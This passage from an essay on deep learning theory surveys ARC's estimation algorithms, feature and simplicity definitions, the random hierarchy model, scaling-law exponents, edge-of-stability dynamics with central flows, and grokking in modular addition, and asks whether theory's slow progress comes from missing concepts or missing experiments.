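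By 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a concrete test for this approach. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as an algorithm that uses an explanation of a network to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs would. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the algorithm has to use it. In *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman credited most of ARC's progress that year to adopting this more specific goal. Neyman is an insider, but his account suggests that choosing a better problem mattered more than getting better at solving problems.

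*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved the goal for wide networks with random weights. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over random inputs. For a single unit, this average can be calculated without running the network. If the unit's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative totals with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. In later layers the totals follow a bell curve only approximately and depend on one another, so the algorithm carries means, correlations and finer corrections from layer to layer.

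Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, sampling needs more computation than their algorithm by a factor proportional to the network's width. They tested the algorithm on networks with 256 units per layer. On networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, it was roughly 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

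The advantage was especially large for rare events. With enough computation to try about 5,700 random inputs, sampling will almost certainly miss an event that happens once in 570,000. The algorithm estimated probabilities of that size with a typical error of under 30 per cent. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test.

None of these networks had been trained, however. When Wu and colleagues used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees hold only for random weights. They expect that estimates for trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the inductive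 step will be much harder.

ARC's approach still needs proofs. A simpler, reasonable-looking version of the algorithm has an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues found the two corrections that fix this by analyzing the errors theoretically, and their experiments confirmed that the algorithm needs them. But the algorithm also works in practice for networks that their theorems don't cover. The theorems require φ to be a polynomial, whereas the main experiments used units that replace negative totals with zero.

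### Which gaps could proof search have closed?

Automated proof search needs a statement to prove, and several gaps in the theory already have one. Wu and colleagues believe their theorems extend to other nonlinear functions, and they have conjectured a formula for how the error grows with depth. Singular learning theory lacks a proof that its estimator converges to the learning coefficient. Once Saxe and colleagues had written down the equations, theorists could have given an automated prover many of the later problems about deep linear networks.

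If today's provers had existed in 2013, the theory of linear networks would probably have been complete within a few years. The rules for choosing learning rates in wide networks might also have been found before 2020, saving engineers a lot of computation. These gains count against the view that proofs never mattered.

Easier proofs would have been much less likely to help theorists predict what a network learns from photographs or text. A prover could have confirmed that the modes of a linear network interfere once nonlinearity returns, but it would have had nothing to reason about in their place. To guarantee something about a particular trained network, it would have had to account for errors that may cancel without any short explanation. Heuristic estimates might avoid this second problem, but so far they work only on networks that haven't yet learned anything that needs explaining.

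## Is the missing ingredient a concept?

For nonlinear networks trained on photographs or text, theorists have no equivalent of the modes of a linear network. They lack a formal definition of a feature, an agreed measure of the simplicity that networks are biased toward, and a description of the structure in natural data that makes learning possible.

Until someone defines what a feature is, the claim "this network detects wheels" is neither true nor false, so no one can prove it. Any proof would also have to assume something about photographs, since no learning method generalizes on completely arbitrary data.

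### What counts as a feature?

Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of a network's hidden activity. The further the activity extends along the "wheel" direction, the more strongly the network represents a wheel. Simon and colleagues list this among the field's working assumptions that still need a mathematical basis. They also list the assumptions that only a few features are active on any one input and that each feature belongs to particular parts of the network.

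Directions alone are not enough to define a feature. Suppose a network stores three features in two hidden units, using arrows 120 degrees apart. The arrows add up to zero, so an input with all three features produces the same activity as an input with none. If only one feature is present, a reading along either of the other two arrows gives −1/2 instead of 0. The arrows are useful only if the features rarely occur together, so the definition depends on the data as well as the network. The definition also needs a reason to pick these three directions out of the infinitely many in the plane. Some features may not be single directions, since Engels and co-workers reported in 2024 that some language model features take up more than one dimension.

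A more precise proposal starts from the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how sensitive the network is to each input number. In 2024 Radhakrishnan and co-workers found that the first-layer weights of a trained network tend to line up with the input directions to which the network is most sensitive on average. For the classifier that tells boats from buses, squaring the two sensitivities gives 0.01 for shape and 0.09 for background, which correctly picks out the background. But for CIFAR-10 photographs, the same calculation gives a table of about 9 million entries, each relating a pair of pixel values, and no entry represents a concept such as "wheel". Simon and colleagues also describe the alignment rule as inexact and only partly explained.

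A causal test was also proposed in 2025. Roughly, a variable in a proposed algorithm is present in a network if changing the corresponding activity changes the network's output as the algorithm implies. This is a good test, but someone must first propose the algorithm.

Theorists agree that for a network to learn features, its hidden activity on a given input must at least change during training. This condition excludes the neural tangent kernel limit, but a network that memorizes random labels can also meet it. So far, the precise definitions barely address what features mean, and definitions that do address it rely on people to judge what counts as a feature.

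### Simple in what sense?

Many theorists believe that training favors simple functions, but they disagree about what "simple" means. One measure is a function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Kolmogorov complexity is the ideal version of the file sizes that Wilson and others use in generalization bounds. No algorithm can compute it in general, and it doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run.

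Suppose the input is a whole number up to about a million and the correct output is the binary digit of π at that position. A program of less than a kilobyte can produce all the answers, while a table of equally many random digits would take up about 131 kilobytes. Measured by program length, the task is very simple. But the program has to do a lot of arithmetic for the later digits, and an ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation on every input, so the network would presumably have to memorize the digits as if they were random.

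Circuit size avoids this problem by counting the elementary operations needed to compute the function. Nobody knows a small circuit for the digits of π, so the task counts as complex. But gradient descent can struggle to find a small circuit even when one exists. For example, deciding whether a hidden set of 50 input bits contains an odd number of ones takes only 49 operations, but is known to be hard to learn from examples.

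The norm of the weights, usually the sum of their squares, is much easier to compute. But it can change when the function doesn't. If a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, doubling one and halving the other raises the sum of squares from 2 to 4.25. A theorist can fix this by taking the smallest norm among all the weights that produce the function.

Some evidence also counts against the norm as an explanation of generalization. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues preprocessed handwritten digits before giving them to a linear classifier, which increased the classifier's norm but lowered its test error. The norm is still relevant to training, because gradient descent on a linear model that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. But the quantity that training minimizes may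 not be the one that makes a function generalize.

Different measures of simplicity suit different settings. Deep linear networks favor functions built from a few modes, and certain classifiers provably end up separating the classes by the widest possible margin. Singular learning theory has its own measure, the learning coefficient. Simon and colleagues say that theorists have precisely characterized the bias toward simplicity only in highly specific settings. Nobody has found a measure that agrees with all of these results and applies to a transformer.

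### What do natural data have in common?

If a task has no special structure, a learner needs training examples close to every possible input. In 50 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbouring examples takes about a million billion (2⁵⁰) times as many. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 for the effective dimension of ImageNet, which has only around ten million photographs. Photographs must therefore have structure that makes them easier to learn.

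They find each of the usual candidates inadequate. Data might lie on a surface of low dimension, but 50 dimensions is still too many. The correct answer might vary smoothly with the input, but it would have to be unrealistically smooth to make up for 50 dimensions. Kernels with fixed features can exploit both properties, so neither explains why deep networks do better. The answer might depend on only a few directions in the input, as in the solvable single-index and multi-index models, but a network with one hidden layer can exploit that. Or the answer might be a sum of contributions from small patches of the image, but that leaves out interactions between distant parts.

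One proposed concept is hierarchy. A face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, and each of these consists of edges that can vary without changing what they depict. The random hierarchy model turns this idea into an artificial language.

Suppose there are ten classes and ten symbols at each of three levels. A randomly written rule book gives each class ten different pairs of top-level symbols that can represent it. Each top-level symbol has ten possible pairs at the next level, and each symbol there has ten possible pairs at the bottom. Pairs that stand for the same higher symbol are synonyms. A class expands into two symbols, then four, then eight, and the network receives only the final eight. There are 100 million possible inputs. The class depends on all eight symbols, so changing a single one can change the class.

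A learner that knew the synonyms could replace each bottom pair with its higher symbol, leaving four symbols, and repeat the process until it reached the class. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks do something similar, and that the number of examples they need is about

P* = (number of classes) × (synonyms per symbol)^(number of levels)

In the example this is 10 × 10³, or 10,000. Adding a fourth level raises it to 100,000, while the number of possible inputs grows from 10⁸ to 10¹⁶. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer had to train on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks did similarly badly when lazy training kept their features fixed, even if their layers matched the levels of the hierarchy.

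The formula comes from a short statistical argument. Because the rules are random, each bottom pair occurs slightly more often with some classes than with others, and synonyms have the same correlations with the classes. A network can group synonyms by these correlations, but only once they exceed the sampling noise. Each extra level weakens the correlations by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of synonyms. Since noise falls only as the square root of the number of examples, each level multiplies the data required by the number of synonyms.

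Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how much the second layer's activity changed when they swapped bottom pairs for their synonyms, relative to the change when they replaced the whole input. This sensitivity and the test error fell at about the same training-set size. They proved that grouping synonyms and detecting the preferences must coincide in a simplified network trained by gradient descent.

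This model is the best argument that the right concept can produce results that harder mathematics could not. In its artificial world, a feature is defined as a hidden symbol that stays the same when one synonym replaces another. Theorists can use a one-line formula to predict which features a network will learn and how many examples it will need. But they wrote the rules of this world themselves. They have no such rules for photographs, and the model excludes ambiguity, which is common in real language.

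### Can measurements of text predict a scaling exponent?

The same research group has since made predictions without the rule book. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues use two measurements to predict how fast a language model's loss falls with more data.

The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For each distance n, they measure how much more or less often every pair of tokens occurs n places apart than chance would imply. The strength of the strongest pattern in these measurements falls roughly as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, the noise is about 1/√P, so patterns are detectable only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). They assume a model cannot use tokens further back than this.

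They also measure how much earlier words help to predict the next token. The remaining uncertainty falls toward its limit roughly as n^(−γ), where n is now the number of earlier tokens available. Replacing n with the greatest usable distance gives

loss above its limit ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

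| Quantity | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of uncertainty, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, 100 times as much text should make the usable distance about 14 times as long and cut the loss above its limit by 57 per cent. The transformers they trained from scratch followed the predictions closely. On WikiText, the range of exponents that fitted the trained models overlapped the predicted range whether they used a few of the eight data points or all of them. On TinyStories, the ranges overlapped when they used up to 10 of the first 12 points. When they plotted the loss separately for each amount of context and rescaled the curves using γ and β, the curves nearly coincided.

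This is a remarkable result for a formula with no adjustable constants, but it is not quite a prediction from text alone. There are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so the researchers estimated it from the losses of a model trained on the most data. Different model designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The correlations in WikiText also follow two different power laws, and the researchers used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens. In these experiments the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest language models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time.

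The formula also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernels, so using the formula still requires knowing something about the learner.

Other attempts in 2026 used simpler models of language. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied a toy model that predicts each word from the previous one. They derived the effect of the model's width from how word frequencies fall off, and report a close match on two real collections of text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) uses random grammars to predict how uncertainty falls with longer contexts. The fit is mostly excellent, but for two families of language models the uncertainty keeps falling at long distances, where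 the predicted uncertainty has nearly levelled off.

### Do the exponents depend on the data at all?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data affect only the constant in a scaling law, not the exponent. They trace the exponent to softmax, the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, the gradients shrink in a way that makes the loss fall as one over the cube root of training time. Since large models see most of their text only once, more training time means more data, so the exponent for the amount of data is also about 1/3.

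They point out that the Chinchilla experiments, a 2022 study of scaling, gave an exponent of 0.28, and that a later reanalysis gave 0.37. When they let the exponent for training time vary in fits to four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They think the formula based on text statistics describes an early stage of training, before the model's predictions become concentrated. They present universality as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

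Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov raise a different problem in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). They trained transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, which contains no power laws. The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data. They then trained on increasingly simplified versions of English, down to text in which each word depends only on the one before. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5, while the exponent for model size changed steadily.

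Doubling the text would cut the loss that more data can remove by 9 per cent with an exponent of 0.141, 21 per cent with 1/3 and 29 per cent with 0.5. Part of the disagreement between these exponents may come from how researchers fit the curves. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the loss that no amount of data can remove can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The rescaled curves in the work on TinyStories and WikiText don't subtract this loss.

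For scaling exponents, the field has several concepts and needs experiments to choose between them. A good experiment would train models well past the early stage on texts with different values of γ/(2β), and fit all the curves the same way. If the exponents differed as the formula predicts, that would be evidence that they depend on the data. If they all settled near 1/3, that would support Liu and Gore.

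### Hoogland's charge

The complaint that theorists work with the wrong concepts is older than these results. Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, argued that classical learning theory uses the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives. He objected to theorems about depth that rely on contrived target functions, to the neural tangent kernel, and to VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. He thought theorists should explain what experimenters observe instead of pursuing bounds as political benchmarks. He considered singular learning theory the most promising alternative.

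One commenter replied that the gold standard for a theory is predicting non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory did this even less well than the kernel theory Hoogland derided. The commenter also listed papers from other research programmes that seemed at least as promising. Another, Ege Erdil, was still waiting for any deep learning theory to make concrete predictions about things nobody had yet observed. Daniel Paleka defended theorists as honest researchers who wanted to bring their work closer to current models, and urged Hoogland to submit a paper to them. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence. He also conceded that interesting new work was under way and that much of his argument depended on the word "classical".

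The concession matters because theorists had already corrected some of these faults. By 2023 the mean-field limit was five years old, engineers had a tested way to use it, and there were non-vacuous bounds based on description length. Hoogland was right that some of the old concepts had failed, but no one can yet use their replacements, including the one he preferred, to predict which features a large network will learn.

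### Is the missing part in the data, or is there no short theory?

In April 2026 a commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that the failure of deep learning theory is informative because the theory is good. The commenter thought a crude account of the learning process could fail for many reasons, but when a sophisticated one fails, the complexity it leaves unexplained is more likely to be in the data. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where knowing how single neurons work helps researchers tell how much of a brain's complexity must come from how they are organized.

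The reviewer objected that theorists had sophisticated mathematics in 2016 too, and that the experiment with random labels had already shown that an explanation must refer to the data. If a decade of learning theory had produced so little of practical use, the reviewer saw no reason to expect more from a theory of data. The reviewer also asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

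The commenter's argument doesn't work because theorists still have much to explain about the learning process. Even for the random hierarchy model, where the structure of the data is fully known, the formula for ordinary deep networks rests on experiments and a statistical estimate, and the proof covers only a simplified network. Simon and colleagues seem right that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from them.

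The reviewer's question is harder to answer, because the behaviour of a network with billions of weights, trained on much of the internet, might depend on millions of separate facts, with no summary much shorter than the full list. But the answer may differ from one behaviour to another. The commenter noted that nearly any large collection of molecules behaves like a gas under the right conditions, while when a metal part breaks can depend on flaws in that particular part. Average loss may be like the gas, but the gender associations of the BERT models look more like the metal because they varied with the random seed, and a theory of them could at best give probabilities.

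### The case against the diagnosis

People can easily blame any failure on a missing concept, and the claim is almost impossible to refute because they don't have to say what the concept is.

The claim that a concept is missing has been wrong before, or at least exaggerated. When experiments in 2016 showed that networks could fit random labels, many people concluded that learning theory needed new foundations. But as a commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* pointed out, PAC-Bayes was already in a standard textbook from 2014. On this view, theorists already had the framework and only needed to find the right measure of complexity for it.

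The recent progress on data also relies on old ideas. The random hierarchy model is a kind of context-free grammar, which linguists have used since the 1950s. The formula for scaling exponents combines correlations with entropy, Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of uncertainty. Its assumption about how uncertainty falls as context gets longer goes back to a 1990 conjecture. Combining these ideas and measuring the quantities at scale was new.

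This objection is strong for scaling exponents and moderately strong for simplicity, where theorists have several candidates and could test them on more networks. It is weaker for features. Theorists have had grammars for decades, but nobody has been able to write down the one that a language model learns, and the proposed definitions don't include a method for finding it.

### How could anyone tell?

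The history of physics offers examples of both a missing concept and a hard calculation. The same discussion of *The paper that killed deep learning theory* included the example of Lord Kelvin, who estimated that the sun was about 20 million years old. Biologists already had evidence for hundreds of millions of years or more. Kelvin's calculation was competent, but he didn't know about radioactivity or relativity, and he couldn't have found the right age with the physics he had. By the late 1920s, physicists knew what holds up a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar then combined that knowledge with relativity to calculate the greatest mass such a star can have, which was difficult but required no new concept.

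Theorists could look for similar signs in neural networks. For example, they could train 1,000 networks on different datasets, record each one's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions about unfamiliar inputs, and search for a few numbers that predict the answers of new networks.

If five numbers computed from the data and the design before training predicted 95 per cent of the answers, those numbers would be the missing concept. The boat classifier is a small example, since the relative strength of background and shape determines how it classifies a boat on a trailer. If theorists could find the five numbers only by measuring trained networks, they would have a working concept but would still need a way to calculate its value before training. If five numbers predicted 55 per cent of the answers, 500 predicted 65 per cent and 50,000 predicted 90 per cent, these answers would probably have no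 short theory.

That last conclusion would always be uncertain, because the researchers might have tried the wrong numbers. No general method can show that a description is the shortest possible, for the same reason that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Only a successful search would settle whether a short theory exists. Anyone who says a concept is missing should therefore say which predictions it would allow, so that others can check whether a proposed concept allows them.

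## Did experiments lead while theory followed?

Theorists sometimes get a new concept from a measurement, when someone plots a quantity and sees a pattern that gives them something definite to explain. Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and others found laws in data before anyone could derive them, and expect deep learning to develop the same way. If they are right, a shortage of good experiments might explain much of the slow progress.

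### Learning mechanics as a programme

Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence that a theory is coming. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and others become tractable in a limit such as infinite width. A few measurable quantities obey simple laws. Theorists can work out the effects of some training settings in isolation, as they did with μP. Finally, networks with different designs often end up alike.

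Simon and colleagues want the programme to predict accurately what typically happens rather than provide worst-case guarantees such as generalization bounds. They judge a prediction by how close it comes to the measured value. They also want theorists to state where a theory stops working, and they expect their own to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

Experimenters can record every weight and gradient in a network, but they struggle to find the few quantities, among billions of numbers, that behave simply. Most averages follow no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them against the right variable.

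The programme also includes a claim that experiments could refute. Theorists who study infinite networks usually assume that a real network is a coarse approximation to an infinite one, much as the grid in a weather model approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. It implies that shrinking a network saves money but generally makes it worse, and they say it would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could get another way. The hypothesis has held up so far, provided that theorists choose the right limit, since making a network very wide can make it worse under the kernel scaling but usually doesn't under μP.

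### The edge of stability

The clearest case of a measurement that led to a theory concerns the learning rate η. If the loss along one direction is ½ax², where a is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.01 and a = 190, the factor is −0.9, so x switches sides of the minimum at each step but gets closer to it. With a = 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times its starting distance from the minimum. Gradient descent diverges when a is greater than 2/η, which is 200 here.

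The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction, or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Standard optimization theory assumes that the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because gradient descent on a quadratic loss would otherwise diverge.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that gradient descent usually doesn't keep the sharpness below the stability threshold, which is 2 divided by the learning rate. In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using all of them at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings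 grew until the loss jumped about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge. The loss went back to falling, unevenly, and the sharpness hovered around 200 or just above for the rest of the run. When they cut the learning rate to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300.

The plateau is known as the edge of stability, and the climb towards it as progressive sharpening. Engineers could avoid the edge by taking very small steps, but training would be extremely slow. In an image network trained with almost infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so ordinary training would need a learning rate (the step size) below 0.0009 to stay stable.

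The swings stop growing because a network's curvature changes from place to place, unlike that of a quadratic. A loss with two weights is enough to show the effect:

L = ½yx² − 0.01y

This is a valley along the y direction, and y is also the sharpness at the valley floor. Moving along the floor lowers the loss but makes the walls steeper. Gradient descent therefore increases y until it passes 2/η, and x begins to swing. The gradient in the y direction is ½x² − 0.01, which is positive once x² exceeds 0.02. The next step then reduces y, which makes the walls less steep. The swings shrink and y starts to climb again. For y to stay near 2/η in the long run, x² has to average 0.02.

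Simon and colleagues credit Damian and co-workers (2022) with a general account of this self-stabilization. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function with the same behaviour and explained rigorously why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. Real networks are harder to analyze because several directions often reach the edge of stability together, and their swings interact chaotically.

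### From a plateau to a calculation

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by averaging over the swings. If S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings, the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. The first term is ordinary gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. The second pushes the weights towards flatter regions. When one direction is at the edge and S would otherwise keep rising, only one value of σ² holds S at 2/η:

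σ² = 2(∇S · (−∇L)) / |∇S|²

For the loss with two weights, ∇S has length 1 and points along y, and −∇L has a component of 0.01 in that direction. The formula gives σ² = 0.02, as before. When several directions are at the edge of stability, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues call the result a central flow.

They put the plateau into the equation by hand because experiments had shown that it occurs, so the equation can't explain the plateau. It does let them calculate everything else without adjusting any constants. They compared the flow with actual training for six network designs, including a transformer, on part of CIFAR-10 and on an artificial sorting task. The flow's weights generally stayed close to those of the real network. The flow also matched the smoothed loss, the size of the swings and the network's outputs, while ordinary gradient descent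 in infinitesimal steps took a different path.

Using the equation to predict what a network will learn takes much more computation than training the network, because at every step the computer has to find the sharpest directions and calculate third derivatives of the loss. But researchers can do experiments on the equation that they couldn't do on the network. For example, RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, is pushed towards flatter regions by its own swings, so researchers can't switch off that push in the optimizer. Cohen and colleagues switched it off in the flow, which then entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly. RMSProp is therefore fast partly because it moves towards regions where it can take large steps. Theory led here, because researchers could not have learned this from the loss curves alone.

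The flow is less accurate for high learning rates and for units that replace negative totals with zero. It covers only training on the full dataset at every step. Engineers use small batches, for which the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value. Progressive sharpening in realistic networks is still unexplained. Cohen and colleagues also treat the loss as a black box, so their theory does not explain how a preference for flatter regions affects features.

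Most of the later work has tried to make the calculation more rigorous. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the central flow as a limit of gradient descent in a steep valley whose floor has a gentle slope, ε. The weights swing at every step, the swings grow and shrink over about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the floor takes about 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Because the three processes run at such different speeds, theorists can treat them separately. But Berthier does not prove that the approximation converges, and describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

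Other theorists keep more of the detail. The flow in *Edge Flow* (2026) has a separate equation for the size of the swings, so it reproduces the way the sharpness first overshoots 2/η. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η instead. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, showed that the central flow and a rival called rod flow both follow from one function of two successive settings of the weights, w and w′:

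L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

This function is stationary when training has settled at w = w′ or alternates forever between w and w′. Rod flow averages over the individual swings but tracks how they grow and shrink, while the central flow averages over both the swings and their changes in size. Regis and Chewi also derived central flows for training with momentum and for Adam, and tested them on small networks.

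Researchers had a clean measurement in 2021, a mechanism in 2022 and a working calculation in 2024. They still lack a general proof that the central flow is accurate, but this has not held them back.

### Adding on a clock face

Most of this concerns how networks train rather than what they learn. Modular addition is a rare case in which theorists have derived the features a network learns. The task is to add two numbers on a clock face with p hours, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. In 2022 Power and co-workers described small transformers that soon got all their training sums right but did badly on unseen sums. After much more training, the transformers got almost all the unseen sums right too. The researchers named this delayed generalization "grokking".

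In 2023 Nanda and co-workers took apart a small transformer that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. It represented each number as a position on a circle, using the sine and cosine of an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The rule for adding angles gives

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0.5

and the corresponding rule for the sine gives about 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this position. The right answer scores 1, but the answers 1 and 3 come close, with 0.87.

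The network separates them by using several circles. Suppose that on a second circle each hour is a turn of 150 degrees instead of 30. The answer 3 is then far from 2 and scores −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the right answer scores 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1. Nanda and co-workers found a handful of such circles in their network. They also measured how far the algorithm had formed, and found that it developed gradually while accuracy on new sums still appeared not to improve.

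Morwani and co-workers derived the circles later in 2023. They asked which weights, for a given overall size, produce the largest gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Other theorists had shown that training pushes many classifiers towards such solutions. For a network with one hidden layer whose units square their totals, Morwani and co-workers proved that the best solution uses circles, and that it uses every possible one. Squaring provides the products in the angle rule, because (u + v)² contains the term 2uv. With 113 hours there are 56 circles, and adding their scores gives 56 for the right answer and −½ for each wrong one.

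In 2025 Kunin and co-workers trained a similar network from very small starting weights. They found that it learns the circles one at a time, beginning with those strongest in the input encoding. This resembles how deep linear networks learn their modes.

The mathematics needed for the first derivation was available by about 2020, but nobody had a reason to apply it to this problem until researchers had seen grokking and looked inside the network. A missing experiment therefore held the work back. The result has two limitations. The proof applies to a simpler network, not to the transformer, which used only a few circles. The task also has an exact symmetry, since moving one number forward an hour and the other back an hour never changes the answer. Photographs and text have no comparably simple rule from which to derive features.

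### Laws without a derivation

Scaling laws show that a clear regularity doesn't always lead to a theory. Researchers reported that loss falls as a power law in 2017 and again, for language models, in 2020. In 2022 Hoffmann and co-workers fitted the results of many training runs with

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The computation required is roughly proportional to N × D, so an engineer can use the formula to divide a fixed budget between them. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, it gives a loss of 1.99. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which needs a similar amount of computation, it gives 1.94. Hoffmann and co-workers trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests.

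A year later OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. Both forecasts were made before the results were measured and had large practical consequences, but they were extrapolated from earlier measurements rather than derived from a theory.

Theorists made faster progress on the edge of stability than on scaling laws, probably in part because they already knew the number 2/η. It is the curvature above which gradient descent with learning rate η diverges on a quadratic, so they could guess where to look for an explanation. They couldn't do the same with a scaling exponent of 0.28 or 0.34, though they might with Liu and Gore's proposed exponent of 1/3, if it holds up.

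Some of the theory of double descent came first. Test error often peaks when a model has just enough adjustable numbers to fit its training data, then falls again as the model grows. At the peak, a curve with as many coefficients as data points can pass through the points in only one way, and it has to swing wildly to fit the noise. With more coefficients, training can produce a gentler curve. Physicists calculated similar peaks for simple linear models around 1990, but most machine learning researchers did not notice. Belkin and co-workers drew wide attention to the pattern from 2018 onwards.

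### Were experiments scarce?

There is a good case that theory suffered from a lack of experiments. Theorists published generalization bounds based on the size of the weights before Nagarajan and Kolter checked them experimentally and found that they grew with the amount of training data. Many solvable models assume Gaussian inputs, and Simon and colleagues say that such simplified data have left a gap between theory and practice. Even the central flow has been tested only on small networks, because it takes so much computation.

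Outsiders also can't experiment on the training of the most capable models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and design, the amount of computation used to train it, and how the company had put together the training data. Researchers can prompt such a model but can't observe its training or retrain it on different text. Small models are not always a substitute. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested, and Simon and colleagues say that researchers noticed some of the similarities between trained networks only after models became much larger.

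But the experiments that mattered most needed little computing power. The network that Cohen and colleagues trained on 5,000 photographs had only about 650,000 weights. Addition on a clock with 113 hours has 12,769 possible sums, few enough for a laptop. The random-label test on CIFAR-10 used a network with about 1.65 million weights. In 2012, AlexNet's designers trained a network with 60 million weights on more than a million photographs, using two graphics cards. Researchers therefore had enough computing power for the random-label test at least four years before Zhang and colleagues published it.

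The edge of stability had already appeared in published results. Cohen and colleagues note that a table in a 2018 paper by Wu and co-workers showed sharpness values close to 2/η at the end of training. A figure in a 2020 paper by Kopitkov and Indelman showed a closely related quantity levelling off at the same value. Jastrzębski and co-workers more or less conjectured the whole pattern in 2020, but they trained only with small batches, which blur it. The pattern is clear only when training uses the full dataset at every step, which engineers almost never do.

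Researchers lacked ideas about which experiments to do. One good experiment each was enough to start theorists working on the edge of stability and modular addition. Theorists have had plenty of data on scaling laws for years, and they still disagree about the explanation. Access to the largest models would probably help them study behaviour that appears only at that scale, but they would still have to work out what to measure.

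### Explaining what is already known

*Quick Paper Review* makes the harsher charge that learning mechanics has mostly produced more learning mechanics, which explains known facts after the event. It makes an exception for rules such as μP, but adds that engineers who train language models don't find the academic theories useful. In its announcement of the paper by Simon and colleagues, Imbue, where Simon works, said that μP is now used to train language models at production scale. Neither source gives figures, so it is hard to tell how widely μP is used.

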